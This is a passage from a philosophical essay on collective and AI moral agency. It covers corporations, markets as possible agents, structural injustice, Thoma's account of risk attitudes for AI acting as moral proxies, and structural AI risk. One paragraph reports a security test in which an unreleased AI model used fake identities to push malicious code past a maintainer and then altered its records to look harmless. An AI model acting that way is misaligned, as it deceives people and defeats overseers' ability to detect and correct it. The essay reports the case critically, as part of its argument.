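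For now, she is more concerned about people treating machines as moral agents when they aren't. She describes an automated gun turret, tested in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea, that needs a human operator's permission to fire. If the operator habitually accepts whatever target the machine selects, the safeguard is only a formality, and the operator may feel that the machine made the decision. List warns of the same danger when he writes that nobody should escape punishment because "the algorithm did it".

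Fourie classes the legal agency of corporations as conventional and their moral agency as contested. He calls both controversial for individual AI systems, and thinks it unlikely that any AI technology meets the threshold for moral agency. He is more open to legal agency for sufficiently capable systems, in addition to the responsibility of their developers and owners. The corporate model is of limited help here, because a court can fine a company and inspect its accounts, but nobody has worked out what duties an AI system could bear or what consequences it should face. The reason for wanting to hold such systems accountable is that their behaviour is hard to detect and steer, which also makes accountability hard to enforce.

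Fourie cites an incident from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute that shows why an ability to converse isn't enough. During a security test, Mythos 5, an unreleased Anthropic model, used fake identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. It responded quite skilfully to the challenge but didn't treat the objection as a reason to stop. A company that shredded its files after a complaint would be behaving in much the same way. We would still blame the company, because there is usually independent evidence that it can take moral reasons into account. Whether such evidence exists for AI systems is disputed.

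Companies are also increasingly combined with AI systems. The programme of a workshop held by the Institute for Ethics in AI, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, includes the questions of whether AI systems could be members of group agents and how this would affect the group's obligations and moral responsibility. The bank with its scoring software is a modest example. Suppose a refused applicant complains that her score is unfair, and the staff can only reply that the software produced it and that they have no authority to change it. Her complaint cannot change the bank's decision, as it once could have. By the test of conversability, the bank has become less of a moral agent, even if its forecasts have improved, and the directors who gave the software the final decision are responsible for that.

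## Markets, ideologies and other patterns without a decision procedure

Unlike a bank, which has a committee that can hear a complaint, a credit market has no one to complain to. Virginia Held's *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970) argues, with qualifications, that people with no decision procedure can still be to blame together, though she thought organised groups are much easier to hold responsible.

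In Held's examples, strangers watch somebody beat or kill a victim. None of them could stop the attack alone, but several could together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she concluded that such a collection of people can be responsible for failing to form a group that can act. She also held that responsibility requires awareness. *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* (Schmid 2016) recounts her example of a visitor who isn't responsible for the deaths in a house because he didn't know that ringing the doorbell would set off a bomb.

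Held added that if the collection is responsible for a failure, so is every member, though perhaps in very different proportions. Schmid objects with a case about an attack on an underground train. One passenger calls the police, then asks the others to help her stop the attack, but they look away. She has done nothing wrong, so she has no share of the blame. Yet the collection that failed to act includes her, since the others should have acted *with* her. Schmid concludes that the failure belongs to all of them together, but only those who refused are personally to blame.

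Other critics doubt that Held's strangers are a random collection. Stanley Bates pointed out that they face the same emergency and can talk to one another. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, imagines a victim trapped under a girder that any two people could have lifted. If we look only at causes, every pair who didn't lift it is equally involved in the death. To pick out the pairs who deserve blame, we need to know who was aware of the victim and wilfully did nothing. Petersson therefore requires a weak form of collective agency, in which people see themselves as parts of one unit that could act.

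This makes Held's answer hard to extend to a market. When five banks share one scoring system and wrongly refuse the same 10,000 people, each bank sees only its own error rate. Until someone compares their files, the banks are in much the same position as the visitor at the door. Once a newspaper publishes the overlap, they are more like the passengers, because they know about the harm and can call each other.

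### The case for treating some patterns as agents

The strangers in Held's example are to blame for not forming an agent. A bolder view is that some large patterns are already agents, even though nobody formed them.

Ant colonies offer some support for the idea that a society might pursue aims through a process that none of its members designed or understands. In some species, when a colony needs a new nest, scouts recruit other ants faster to better sites, and the colony moves to a site once enough ants have gathered there. No ant compares all the sites or knows the rule the colony follows.

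We also can't assume that individuals come first and patterns are only their products. Held (2011), in *Comment on Margaret Gilbert's “Foundations and Consequences of Collective Moral Responsibility”*, objects to theories in which people create social groups by agreement. People are born into families, states and ethnic groups that they mostly didn't choose and can't fully leave. She suggests that such groups may be as real as individuals.

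*Coordination Agents*, a chapter of the self-published online book *The Shape of Experience*, gives the most explicit test for agency at this scale. A pattern counts as a "coordination agent" if it meets all five of the chapter's conditions. The table applies them to a language, a market and a religion.

| Condition | English | The credit market | A religion with a church |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence: the pattern survives the loss or replacement of members | Yes, it has outlived every speaker from 1800 | Yes, banks and borrowers come and go | Yes |
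| Boundaries: the pattern has criteria for who belongs, and actively enforces them | Weakly. Teachers correct mistakes, but nobody expels a speaker | Partly. A regulator licenses the banks | Yes, through baptism, creeds and excommunication |
| Self-regulation: the pattern directs money, information or attention in ways that preserve it | Hardly | Partly. Prices direct savings to borrowers, but falling prices can also spread a panic | Yes, through donations and a calendar of rituals |
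| Modification of members: the pattern changes people in ways that help it last | Arguably. Children who learn it later teach their own | Unclear. Lenders learn to think in scores, which may or may not help the market last | Yes, through religious schooling |
| Adaptive response: the pattern meets threats with self-preserving behaviour | Weakly. Speakers borrow useful words, but a dying language mostly just loses speakers | Yes, if the market itself lobbies | Yes, through changes of doctrine |

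*Coordination Agents* counts religions and markets as agents but languages only as "attractors". Of the three, religions best fit the category of agent. The distinction between markets and languages is less secure, because English meets the fourth condition at least as well as the credit market does.

The chapter also argues that many coordination agents have models of themselves. The more a system's own actions shape what it later observes, the more useful such a model is. A nation's laws change the society it later measures, so it takes a census. A corporation has accounts, and a religion has a theology. These are good examples, but they all come from bodies with officials who compile the census or write the theology. A market's statistics usually come from a government office or a data company, which would compile them whether or not the market needed them to survive.

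The last four conditions have a similar problem. They describe the pattern itself as enforcing, directing, changing and responding, which assumes much of what the test is meant to establish. The author acknowledges that the criterion is "definitional rather than empirical". To apply it, we have to find out who or what does these things.

In 1890, after the United States government had moved to seize its property, the Mormon church announced the end of polygamy. This was clearly an adaptive response to a threat, but the church had a president and a council of apostles, so a group agent made the change. Belief in the evil eye, by contrast, has spread through many countries with no church to maintain it. It persists and shapes what parents teach their children, but nobody enforces its boundaries or revises its doctrine to save it. By these conditions it looks more like a language than an agent.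 The conditions seem to identify agents most convincingly when the pattern contains an organisation that would count as an agent on its own.

### Whether markets lobby

*Coordination Agents* cites a market that lobbies for deregulation as an example of a pattern that changes the conditions it needs to persist. One objection is that the firms do the lobbying, not the market. A defender can reply that a bank still refuses a loan when a loan officer types the refusal. To decide between these views, we need a case in which what the market needs to persist and what the firms want would lead to different behaviour.

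Suppose a legislature considers letting credit unions lend to small businesses. The regional market would have more lenders, so credit would be less likely to become scarce if one failed, but the five banks would face more competition. If the market lobbied for its own persistence, it would push for the bill, whereas banks lobbying for profits would push against it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries with enough political influence use it to keep newcomers out. If he was right, pressure against the bill is more likely.

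The defender could say that the market aims to stay as it is, with five lenders, but would then be adjusting the aim to fit the lobbying, and would have adjusted it the other way if the banks had supported the bill.

Even lobbying that helps every firm doesn't happen automatically. Suppose a campaign costs £3 million and would bring each of the five banks £1 million. Together they would gain £2 million, but a bank that paid for the campaign alone would lose £2 million. If they split the cost, each pays £600,000 and gains £400,000 overall, but each would gain more if the other four paid for it. Industries usually deal with this problem by founding a trade association with compulsory dues and a board. So when an industry lobbies collectively, it normally does so through a group agent.

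The bank's rules assign the loan officer her task, and if she stops doing it, her manager notices and replaces her. But nothing assigns the five banks the task of keeping the market going, and nobody corrects a bank that neglects it.

*The Shape of Experience* also argues that sceptics can't see the agent because they suppress the tendency to perceive purpose. An observer who suppresses it sees a market as a mechanism, while one who doesn't sees something that wants growth and punishes inefficiency. The book treats both perceptions as informative. A later chapter, *The Geometry of Capture*, adds that harmful patterns increase this suppression in the people they depend on, and so become harder to see. A defender of the five conditions would do better to drop this argument, because it counts both seeing an agent and failing to see one as evidence that the agent exists.

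### Benefits and the feedback they need

Even if lobbying did help the market survive, it might not happen *because* it helps. The social theorist Jon Elster made this objection to *functional explanations* in Marxism and sociology, notably in *Marxism, Functionalism, and Game Theory* (1982). A functional explanation explains a practice by its benefits to a group or society. Elster argued that it works only if the practice has the benefit, the people responsible neither intend the benefit nor recognise where it comes from, and the benefit keeps the practice going through a causal feedback loop. He complained that social scientists often find a benefit and assume the loop exists.

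*The Geometry of Capture* gives an example of what worried him when it describes some economic systems as requiring an underclass of poor people. Suppose that poverty keeps wages low and that low wages keep firms profitable. This explains some of the profits, but not the poverty. To explain the poverty, the profits would have to help cause it, perhaps because profitable firms pay for campaigns against free job training. That could be true, but it needs its own evidence. And if the firms campaign against training in order to keep wages low, their intentions explain the poverty without any reference to what the system requires.

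The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that we can have good evidence for a functional explanation before we know the mechanism. People could reasonably think that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly, even before Darwin explained how this came about. This seems right, but the evidence has to come from a pattern of cases. One economy with both poverty and profits is not enough to show that an economy maintains poverty because poverty benefits it. Someone who thinks so should compare many economies and show that poverty tends to last where it would be useful and to shrink where it wouldn't.

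Theories of cultural selection are attempts to supply the missing mechanism. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) describes a group's shared sense of appropriate behaviour as a culturally evolved technology for resolving conflicts. In this account, norms depend on sanctions, meaning words or actions that convey approval or disapproval. If a community reliably disapproves of people who break promises, its members keep more promises and children learn to disapprove too.

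This is a real feedback loop, but the benefit plays no part in it. People could disapprove just as reliably of anyone who refuses to fight duels, and the duels would continue even though everybody would be better off without them. As Leibo and colleagues acknowledge, appropriateness can stabilise bad behaviour too. So a norm's survival doesn't show that it is good for the group.

The benefit matters only if there is selection between groups or between their customs. Religions are a plausible example. The Shakers, a Christian sect, required celibacy and so could grow only through converts and adoption, and they have almost disappeared. Religions that encouraged large families had an advantage, whether or not anyone intended it. But selection between whole groups is slow. In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used records of how often groups in New Guinea died out to estimate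 that it would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread a beneficial custom this way. Customs can spread much faster when groups imitate successful neighbours.

For a market, the competing units are harder to identify. Competition eliminates some banks and spares others, which helps explain why the surviving banks seek profits. *The Geometry of Capture* similarly claims that managers who treat staff as resources outcompete those who treat them as people. It gives no data, but the explanation has the right form. However, selection among banks or managers explains only what the survivors are like, not why the credit market preserves itself. Explaining that by selection would require many credit markets, some of which failed and were replaced by copies of others.

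Selection also produces functions without producing agents. A cactus has spines because spines protected its ancestors from being eaten, but neither the spines nor the line of ancestors had an aim. Similarly, a religion's rule about family size could exist because it helped the religion grow, even if the religion never pursued growth. If a pattern found a way round an obstacle, as the bank does when it replaces a banned fee with another charge, that would be evidence of the pattern's agency, but only if no organisation inside it had planned the workaround. This could happen in principle, but *The Shape of Experience* gives no examples that establish it.

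### From survival norms to moral norms

Suppose these doubts are mistaken, and some ideologies and markets are agents with survival norms. They can then do well or badly, but it may not follow that they can also do right or wrong.

*The Geometry of Capture* compares what a pattern needs with what its members need. Let $V_G$ be the set of conditions in which the pattern can persist, and $V_h$ the set in which a member $h$ can. The pattern is "parasitic" if

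$$\exists\, s \in V_G : s \notin \bigcap_h V_h$$

In words, there is at least one condition in which the pattern survives and some member doesn't. The chapter glosses this as saying that the pattern can survive *only* if its people suffer or die, which is a much stronger claim:

$$V_G \cap \bigcap_h V_h = \emptyset$$

Under the first formula, any pattern that can survive the death of a member, as the first of the five conditions requires, is parasitic. This includes a chess club that would outlive its treasurer. The second formula is closer to what the author seems to mean, and fits a cult that would collapse if its members were allowed to live normal lives.

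Even a pattern that is parasitic in the stronger sense may not be *doing* anything wrong. A nationalist ideology, for example, might attract followers only while they have an enemy to fear. If peace comes and the followers drift away, that is bad by the ideology's own standard. But this shows only that the followers must go on fearing someone if the ideology is to last. It gives no moral reason to keep them afraid. A moral norm against stirring up hatred would apply even if the ideology died out as a result.

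The moral norm clearly binds the people who spread the ideology. It may also bind a nationalist party whose congress can debate whether its slogans are cruel. But the ideology itself has no part that could consider the question. If hatred declined because thousands of followers changed their minds, each follower would be responding to moral reasons, but the ideology would not be a further agent responding to them.

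This is why most accounts deny moral agency to such patterns. Petersson argues that moral blame has to rest on reasons that could in principle appeal to whoever receives it. *The Geometry of Capture* likens the market to a furnace, which has no intentions and which nobody can argue with. By Petersson's standard, that is a good reason not to blame the market. Another obstacle is that nobody can commit a market to anything. In *Five elements of group agency* (2023), a group agent must have an authorised spokesperson or a constructed voice through which it can make and honour commitments. Each of the five banks can promise to review its refusals, but nobody can make that promise for the credit market.

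When buyers leave a market for moral reasons, prices respond to how many leave, not to whether their reasons are good. In the 1790s, many British households stopped buying sugar grown by enslaved people, and merchants lost sales. A shop would lose sales in the same way if customers avoided it because they despised its owner's religion. A bank can also lose customers for bad reasons, but its committee can at least ask whether a complaint is justified before deciding what to do about it.

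An argument from survival norms to moral agency needs another premise, and one option is to expect less of a moral agent. *Ogregores & Morality* (2023), a blog post on the moral status of organisations, reports a distinction by Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders. An agent that causes good or evil is morally *accountable*, but it is morally *responsible* only if it has the right intentional states. The post objects that a hurricane would then be accountable. This is a little unfair, since Floridi and Sanders require an agent to be able to change its own rules, which a hurricane can't do. A market might qualify as an agent, but calling it accountable would mean only that it is a source of harm that people may restrain or dismantle, which they can do without deciding whether it is an agent.

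A more ambitious premise would be that simply being an agent commits something to moral norms. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard has defended such a view for people, arguing that someone who acts must be able to endorse the principles they act on. Her argument starts from the ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether it is a good reason to act, so it doesn't extend to patterns that lack this ability, however well they maintain themselves.

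A pattern that nobody can blame might still be a moral patient. *The Geometry of Capture* gives a system moral weight according to how integrated its experience is, and ranks a person's suffering above that of a coordination agent. In the paper's simulations of interacting artificial patterns, the collective was only 0.01 to 0.12 times as integrated as an individual. Individual patterns became more integrated when others were present, but they didn't merge into a larger subject. Simulations this simple are weak evidence about nations, but they don't support the claim that a market has interests of its own.

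### Duties without a collective agent

If a market or an ideology isn't a moral agent, it may seem that nobody is responsible for the harm it does. Some philosophers avoid this conclusion by holding unorganised groups responsible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Larry May, Howard McGary and Marilyn Friedman argue that shared attitudes such as racism can make groups like "white Americans" responsible for oppression in some cases. Peter French replies that these groups aren't organised enough to be held responsible. Petersson worries about who belongs to the guilty group, since someone may share the skin colour of those who caused a harm and have no other connection with it.

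*Collective Responsibility Should be Treated as a Virtue* (2022) makes the milder proposal that we ask whether a disorganised group is responsible or irresponsible in character, instead of whether it is responsible for a particular act. We could then call a region's lenders irresponsible if they never look at the combined effect of their decisions. That criticism seems fair, but it doesn't give any of them guidance on what to do next.

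Stephanie Collins argues that only a group with a decision procedure can have duties, so a random set of bathers on a beach has no duty to save a drowning swimmer. But each bather may have a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can save the swimmer, for example by shouting for a rope or following the instructions of someone who has taken charge. These duties are easier to act on because they fall on agents that already exist. In the lending case, once the overlap in refusals is public, each bank should take steps towards forming a body that can correct it, such as a joint panel to review applicants whom all five have refused.

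Bill Wringe thinks this leaves something out. In *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* (2010), he defends the idea that humanity as a whole can have obligations, such as making sure everyone has enough to eat. Humanity isn't an agent, and many philosophers think only agents can have obligations, because an obligation must be able to guide somebody's action. Wringe replies that it can guide someone other than its bearer. An obligation can fall on humanity and be addressed to individual people, who can understand it and work out what it requires of them.

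The two views give similar advice at first, but they describe failure differently. Suppose one bank argues for the review panel at every opportunity, but the other four refuse. Collins can say that this bank has done its duty and the others have not. Wringe can say the same about the banks, and add that the wider community still has an unmet obligation to the 10,000 applicants. That gives the willing bank, and everyone else, a reason to look for another route, such as asking the legislature to act. Collins could reach the same conclusion by saying that the duty to take steps lasts as long as useful steps remain. But it is easier to explain why people must keep looking if there is already something they ought to achieve together.

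*On the Relation Between Collective Responsibility and Collective Duties* (2020) argues that a group that isn't an agent can be collectively responsible without having violated any collective duty. If that is right, accepting Collins's view of duties doesn't settle whether Schmid's passengers failed together.

Iris Marion Young starts from the harm rather than the group. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. Flats near her job are too expensive, so she looks further out and spends her savings on a car. When she finds a flat, the landlord wants three months' rent in advance, which she no longer has. Nobody has broken the law or treated her badly, but she and her children may become homeless. Young calls this *structural injustice*, in which ordinary social processes expose large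 groups of people to deprivation or domination while opening up opportunities for others.

Young argues that everyone whose actions contribute to such processes shares responsibility for changing them. This responsibility is forward-looking, and she deliberately separates it from guilt because blame singles out a few people, leaves the background rules alone and makes the accused defensive when cooperation is needed. How much a person should do depends on their power over the process, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it, and their ability to organise with others. In the lending case, the software supplier has the most power and the banks are best placed to organise. Borrowers whom the system favours have some responsibility because they benefit.

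More controversially, the refused applicants share responsibility too, since they have the strongest interest in change and know things about the refusals that nobody else does. Asking them to campaign after being refused loans seems harsh. Young answers that this responsibility isn't a punishment, and that reforms designed without the people affected often go wrong. This is a persuasive reason for the banks to listen to the applicants, but a less persuasive reason to expect a baker who now works two jobs to campaign.

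Martha Nussbaum raised a more serious difficulty in her foreword to Young's book. If people have a responsibility to act and do nothing year after year, it is hard to see why we shouldn't eventually blame them. A responsibility that only looks forward would let them escape blame indefinitely. Nussbaum seems right about this. The banks weren't guilty of the first 10,000 refusals if they couldn't have known about them. But once the figures are public and the banks have had time to agree on a remedy, each bank that refuses to cooperate is to blame for doing so, and its directors may be too, even though the credit market itself still can't be blamed.

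## How the right attitude to risk depends on whose choice it is

The designer of a self-driving car decides in advance what thousands of cars will do in the same emergency, while a human driver decides only for her own car. Thoma (2022) argues in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that the designer and the driver can reasonably want different attitudes to risk, even if they agree on what is at stake and how likely each outcome is.

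### The moral proxy problem

Johanna Thoma, a philosopher who works on decision theory, considers AI systems that make decisions by themselves but can't bear moral responsibility for them. She treats such a system as a *moral proxy* that acts on some human's behalf. The *moral proxy problem* is deciding whether the system stands in for a low-level agent, such as its user or the person whose job it took over, or a high-level agent, such as a designer or regulator, who can control many systems at once.

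Much writing on AI ethics assumes the first answer. For example, MIT's Moral Machine website asked people worldwide how a self-driving car should act in unavoidable crashes, and the researchers hoped the answers would inform design. Thoma (2021), in *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf*, objects that this treats the designer's problem as having the same scope as a single driver's. The website's scenarios also leave out uncertainty, although real cars can only estimate what the objects around them will do.

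Engineers usually deal with uncertainty by writing an *objective function* that scores possible outcomes, then programming or training the system to maximise expected utility, with that score as the utility. This makes the system *risk neutral*, so it will always take a 50% chance of 300 points over a certain 100. A *risk-averse* agent might take the 100, accepting a lower average score for a narrower range of outcomes.

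Economists often explain risk aversion by diminishing returns. In a seminar talk on the same problem, Thoma supposes that the benefit of money equals its square root. A sure £100 is then worth 10, and a 50% chance of £300 is worth only 8.66. But some people may be cautious even when each extra unit of something is worth as much to them as the last. Thoma calls this *pure* risk aversion, and a system that maximises its average score cannot be risk averse in this way.

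### One choice or many

Thoma's main example is an automated rescue centre that must send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. If every life counts equally, going to the second accident is better on average, because it saves 1.5 lives. Yet Thoma thinks a human coordinator could choose the first without being irrational or immoral. If the chance of success at the second accident were only 34%, going there would still save slightly more than one life on average, but it seems much harder to defend the claim that the coordinator must take that gamble.

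Suppose a designer has to make 100 such choices at once, with independent outcomes and the same policy each time. Always choosing the first accident saves 100 people. Always choosing the second saves 150 on average, and the chance of saving fewer than 100 is only about 0.04%, so the "safe" policy would almost certainly result in more deaths.

In her other case, a self-driving car approaches a pedestrian stumbling at the roadside while another car, with two passengers, comes up in the next lane. Staying in lane has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian, and changing lanes has a 0.1% chance of killing both passengers. Thoma thinks many people would stay in lane to rule out killing two people. I find this less convincing than the rescue case, since the pedestrian has to bear three times the risk that each passenger would face if the car changed lanes.

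Over 100,000 independent repetitions, though, the totals again differ widely. Staying in lane kills 300 people on average. Changing lanes kills 200 on average and has only about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250.

Some conflicts between users and designers disappear once people think them through. If everyone sets their car to protect its own passengers whatever the harm to others, everyone may be less safe, so each user has a reason to accept a common rule. Thoma's cases are different because the outcomes are independent. Other people's choices don't improve the odds in any single rescue, so a cautious coordinator gains nothing by being less cautious.

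Even if users and designers share responsibility, the designer still has to program one attitude to risk or the other. According to Thoma, following users' attitudes respects reasonable disagreement about risk, and users often have to live with the outcome. But a designer who follows them must disregard deaths that she can foresee in the aggregate. Thoma thinks the right choice may depend on the context.

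### Ten thousand financial assistants

Suppose that 10,000 people each use a copy of the same financial assistant. Each copy must choose between a sure £1,000 and a gamble with a half chance of £3,000 and a half chance of nothing. (The example is invented.)

A gamble is worth £1,500 on average, with a standard deviation of £1,500, because the result is always £1,500 above or below the average. If the 10,000 outcomes are independent, gambling yields a total of £15 million on average, with a standard deviation of

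$$\sqrt{10{,}000}\times £1{,}500 = £150{,}000$$

Taking the sure sums yields £10 million, which is more than 33 standard deviations below the expected total from gambling, so the designer can be practically certain that gambling will bring in more money overall.

A cautious user may still want the £1,000. If she has no other money and the benefit she gets from a sum is its square root, the £1,000 gives her a benefit of 31.6, while the gamble gives her an expected benefit of 27.4. The other 9,999 users don't affect this comparison.

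They may not make a difference to the designer's either. If all the users are like her, the sure sums produce a total benefit of about 316,000, and the gambles about 274,000. So a designer who wants users to be as well off as possible, rather than just as rich as possible, should take the sure sums however many users there are. The argument from large totals works best for goods that count equally whoever receives them, as lives plausibly do. It applies to money if the users are purely risk averse, meaning that they value every pound equally but still dislike the gamble.

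Economists have argued over a similar case since the 1960s. Paul Samuelson's *Risk and Uncertainty* describes how he offered some colleagues a coin toss on which they would win $200 or lose $100. One refused but said he would accept 100 such tosses. Samuelson replied that someone who maximises expected utility, and would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth he might reach during the series, must refuse the series too. The colleague was right that he would almost certainly come out ahead over 100 tosses, but he had ignored how much an unlikely run of losses would hurt.

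The condition about wealth matters. *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) argues that accepting a long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility theory and quite common. For example, the square-root user prefers the sure £1,000 only if she starts with less than £125, so after a win or two she would choose to gamble. But a user who faces the choice only once can't rely on a series of bets.

Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for 100 bets of a hundredth the size. That would have divided the risk, whereas 100 full-sized bets add to it. The assistants don't divide the risk either, because each user holds one whole gamble and no share in anybody else's.

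### When outcomes move together

So far the outcomes have been independent. If every pair of users' outcomes has the same correlation ρ, the variance of the total for N users is

$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}X_i\right)=N\sigma^2\left[1+(N-1)\rho\right]$$

where σ is the standard deviation of one gamble. With N = 10,000, σ = £1,500 and ρ = 0.1, the bracket comes to about 1,001. The standard deviation of the total therefore rises by a factor of nearly 32, from £150,000 to about £4.7 million. The average total is still £15 million.

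| Correlation | Standard deviation of the total | Independent gambles that would spread the risk equally well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £150,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | £1.5 million | 99 |
| 0.1 | £4.7 million | 10 |
| 1 | £15 million | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.1, averaging over 10,000 users reduces risk about as much as averaging over ten people with independent gambles. Adding more users barely helps, because the standard deviation per user levels off at £474, whereas with independent gambles it would fall towards zero.

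But the designer can't tell from the standard deviation how likely a disaster is, so she also needs to know how the gambles come to be correlated. Suppose users win about 66% of the time in good years and 34% in bad years, and both kinds of year are equally likely. The correlation is then 0.1, yet even a bad year yields about £10.3 million on average, slightly more than the sure sums. Suppose instead that the gambles are usually independent, but one time in ten a single coin toss decides all of them. The correlation is again 0.1, but there is a 5% chance that all 10,000 users get nothing.

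Identical models make correlated outcomes likely because copies that have the same training and read the same news will tend to pick the same investment. If that investment fails, it fails for everyone. The outcomes could still be independent if all the assistants decided to gamble but each bought into a different, unrelated business.

A shared mistake would spoil even that arrangement. If the model thinks each business has a 50% chance of success and the true figure is 30%, gambling yields only £9 million on average, and spreading the money across businesses won't raise that average. The copies might also change the odds, for example by all selling at once and pushing down the price. How strongly real AI agents' choices correlate is an empirical question, but with this many users even a small correlation matters.

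Thoma explicitly assumes independence, so correlation limits her conclusion but doesn't refute it. If the outcomes are perfectly correlated, the designer chooses between a sure £10 million and a 50% chance of £30 million. This is the user's choice with larger sums, and the designer has no special reason to be risk neutral about it. She may even have reason to be more cautious than her users. Someone whose family could help her after a loss might sensibly risk £1,000, but not if her relatives' assistants are making the same bet, because her relatives would lose money at the same time. The designer can see that overlap and can reduce it by varying the models or the investments.

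### Those who end with nothing

Even if the outcomes are independent and the total is almost guaranteed, about 5,000 users get nothing when each could have had £1,000. The £3,000 that each of the other users gets doesn't compensate them, and a designer who looks only at the total will overlook them. Thoma mentions, but sets aside, the related worry that an expected-utility maximiser has no reason to toss a coin to decide who does an unpleasant job, although that seems fairer than picking someone outright.

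One reply is that the winners could compensate the losers. If each winner pays £1,000 into a fund, the losers get about £1,000 each and the winners keep £2,000. Nearly everyone then does about as well as with the sure sum, or better. If the users instead share all the proceeds equally, each gets about £1,500, with a standard deviation of only £15. The cautious user should be delighted with this arrangement, which gives her the small share in many bets that Samuelson recommended.

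Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind used the same idea in 1970 to argue that governments should ignore uncertainty when they evaluate public investments. Their reason, which Gardner (1979) quotes in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*, is that a government spreads the risk of each investment over many people, not that it pools investments. *A note on the arrow-lind theorem* explains that the argument requires, among other conditions, that the returns are independent of people's other income and that each person's share shrinks towards zero as the population grows. Similarly, Sharpe and Tani show in *Size Matters* that an insurance syndicate made up of risk-averse members acts more and more as if it were risk neutral as it grows, provided that its payoffs don't correlate with its members' incomes.

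Compensation answers the loser's objection only if someone pays it; it isn't enough that the winners could have shared. It is also least reliable when people need it most, since a fund can't pay out if all 10,000 gambles fail together. In a paper on government relief for large losses, Shavell argues that even the best private arrangements for sharing very large risks won't cover them completely. And the lives saved at the second accident can't be shared with the person left behind at the first.

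Prior consent is a better reply when lives are at stake. Suppose there is one victim at the first accident and three at the second, and nobody knows in advance which of the four they will be. Each person has a 25% chance of survival under the safe policy and a 37.5% chance (3/4 × 1/2) under the risky one. Even a very cautious person who only wants to survive should agree to the risky policy, because there is no outcome between living and dying that she could choose as a safer option.

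This depends on everyone having similar chances of being in each position. If solo hikers are always the lone victims, the risky policy means abandoning them every time, and they have no reason to consent to it.

When money is at stake, prior consent gives nearly the opposite result. The cautious user refuses because she knows she has a 50% chance of getting nothing. She would agree if the proceeds went into a common pool, so here consent depends on compensation.

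Alternatively, the designer could let users choose their assistant's attitude to risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares this to retirement savings plans, which offer conservative, moderate and aggressive funds and publish figures for each. In one table of these figures, the conservative fund's worst loss was 14% and the aggressive fund's was 44.4%. People who choose with this information take on some responsibility for the result, though a designer might still refuse to offer an assistant that would spend all of a user's money on lottery tickets.

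That leaves users who haven't chosen. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks we should treat people whose attitude to risk we don't know as being as cautious as is reasonable. If the back seat belts in your car are broken, she argues, you need your passengers' permission to drive anyway, but you don't need it to fix the belts and turn up late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that people can also complain about losing the chance of a gain, and that treating this complaint as less serious than one about a loss already assumes a good deal of risk aversion. The seat belt example is persuasive partly because the safe choice has such a small downside, whereas taking the sure £1,000 costs each user £500 on average.

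### A norm without a collective agent

The duty to consider the aggregate falls on the designer or regulator, who may be one ordinary person with control over many cases. This argument doesn't require the 10,000 users to form an agent. They have no common decision procedure and wouldn't meet the conditions for group responsibility. How someone should choose can therefore depend on scale even if no collective moral agent exists.

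The most basic moral norms don't seem to change with scale. Perhaps everyone should follow one principle, such as not giving up too much to protect against bad outcomes, and the designer just has different options from the user. Thoma's argument doesn't show otherwise, and she points out that neither party is inconsistent, since they face different choices. But a machine needs a more specific rule, such as "send the team to the second accident", and the right rule at that level depends on how many cases it will govern. It also depends on how strongly the outcomes are correlated and on who bears the losses. A regulator can't learn any of these things by testing a single copy.

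## How harm can arise above any single AI system

For a long time, writers on AI risk focused on a single faulty system or bad user. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this focus leaves out many of the ways technology does harm.

### Accident, misuse and structure

At the time, analysts commonly sorted AI risks into two kinds. In an accident, a system behaves in a way that nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In misuse, somebody applies the technology unethically, for example by faking a politician's voice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a structural perspective, and *structural risk* has come to mean risk that comes from the arrangement of actors and incentives. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly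 and completely or not at all, which helped to start the war and widen it. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. (Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.)

AI could change the structure in which people make decisions. For example, it might make submarines and missiles so easy to track that nuclear states no longer trust their ability to retaliate after an attack. In a crisis, even a state that only wanted to defend itself would then be under pressure to escalate first, and the fighting need not involve any AI.

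Existing pressures can also cause what looks like an AI accident. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected her early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

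Zwetsloot and Dafoe tell the perspectives apart by asking what would happen if one agent behaved differently. Changing that agent's behaviour greatly reduces the risk if the problem is a malicious user or a careless engineer, but makes little difference if the problem is structural. They give the example of an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off.

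Under this test, one of the five banks that share scoring software can remove nine-tenths of the harm by itself, even though the problem appears only across the whole market. If one bank switches to an unrelated system that is equally inaccurate, it refuses only a tenth of the 10,000 people whom the other four still turn away. The number whom no bank will serve therefore falls to about 1,000.

The word "structural" can also mislead people about blame. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that it suggests no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. That would be a mistake in the Uber case, because the engineers were under pressure but also chose to switch off the brake. Most disasters have several kinds of cause, so *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) warns that if we reserve "structural"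 for risks where structural causes are especially important, the category will have vague boundaries.

### A process that doesn't depend on who carries it out

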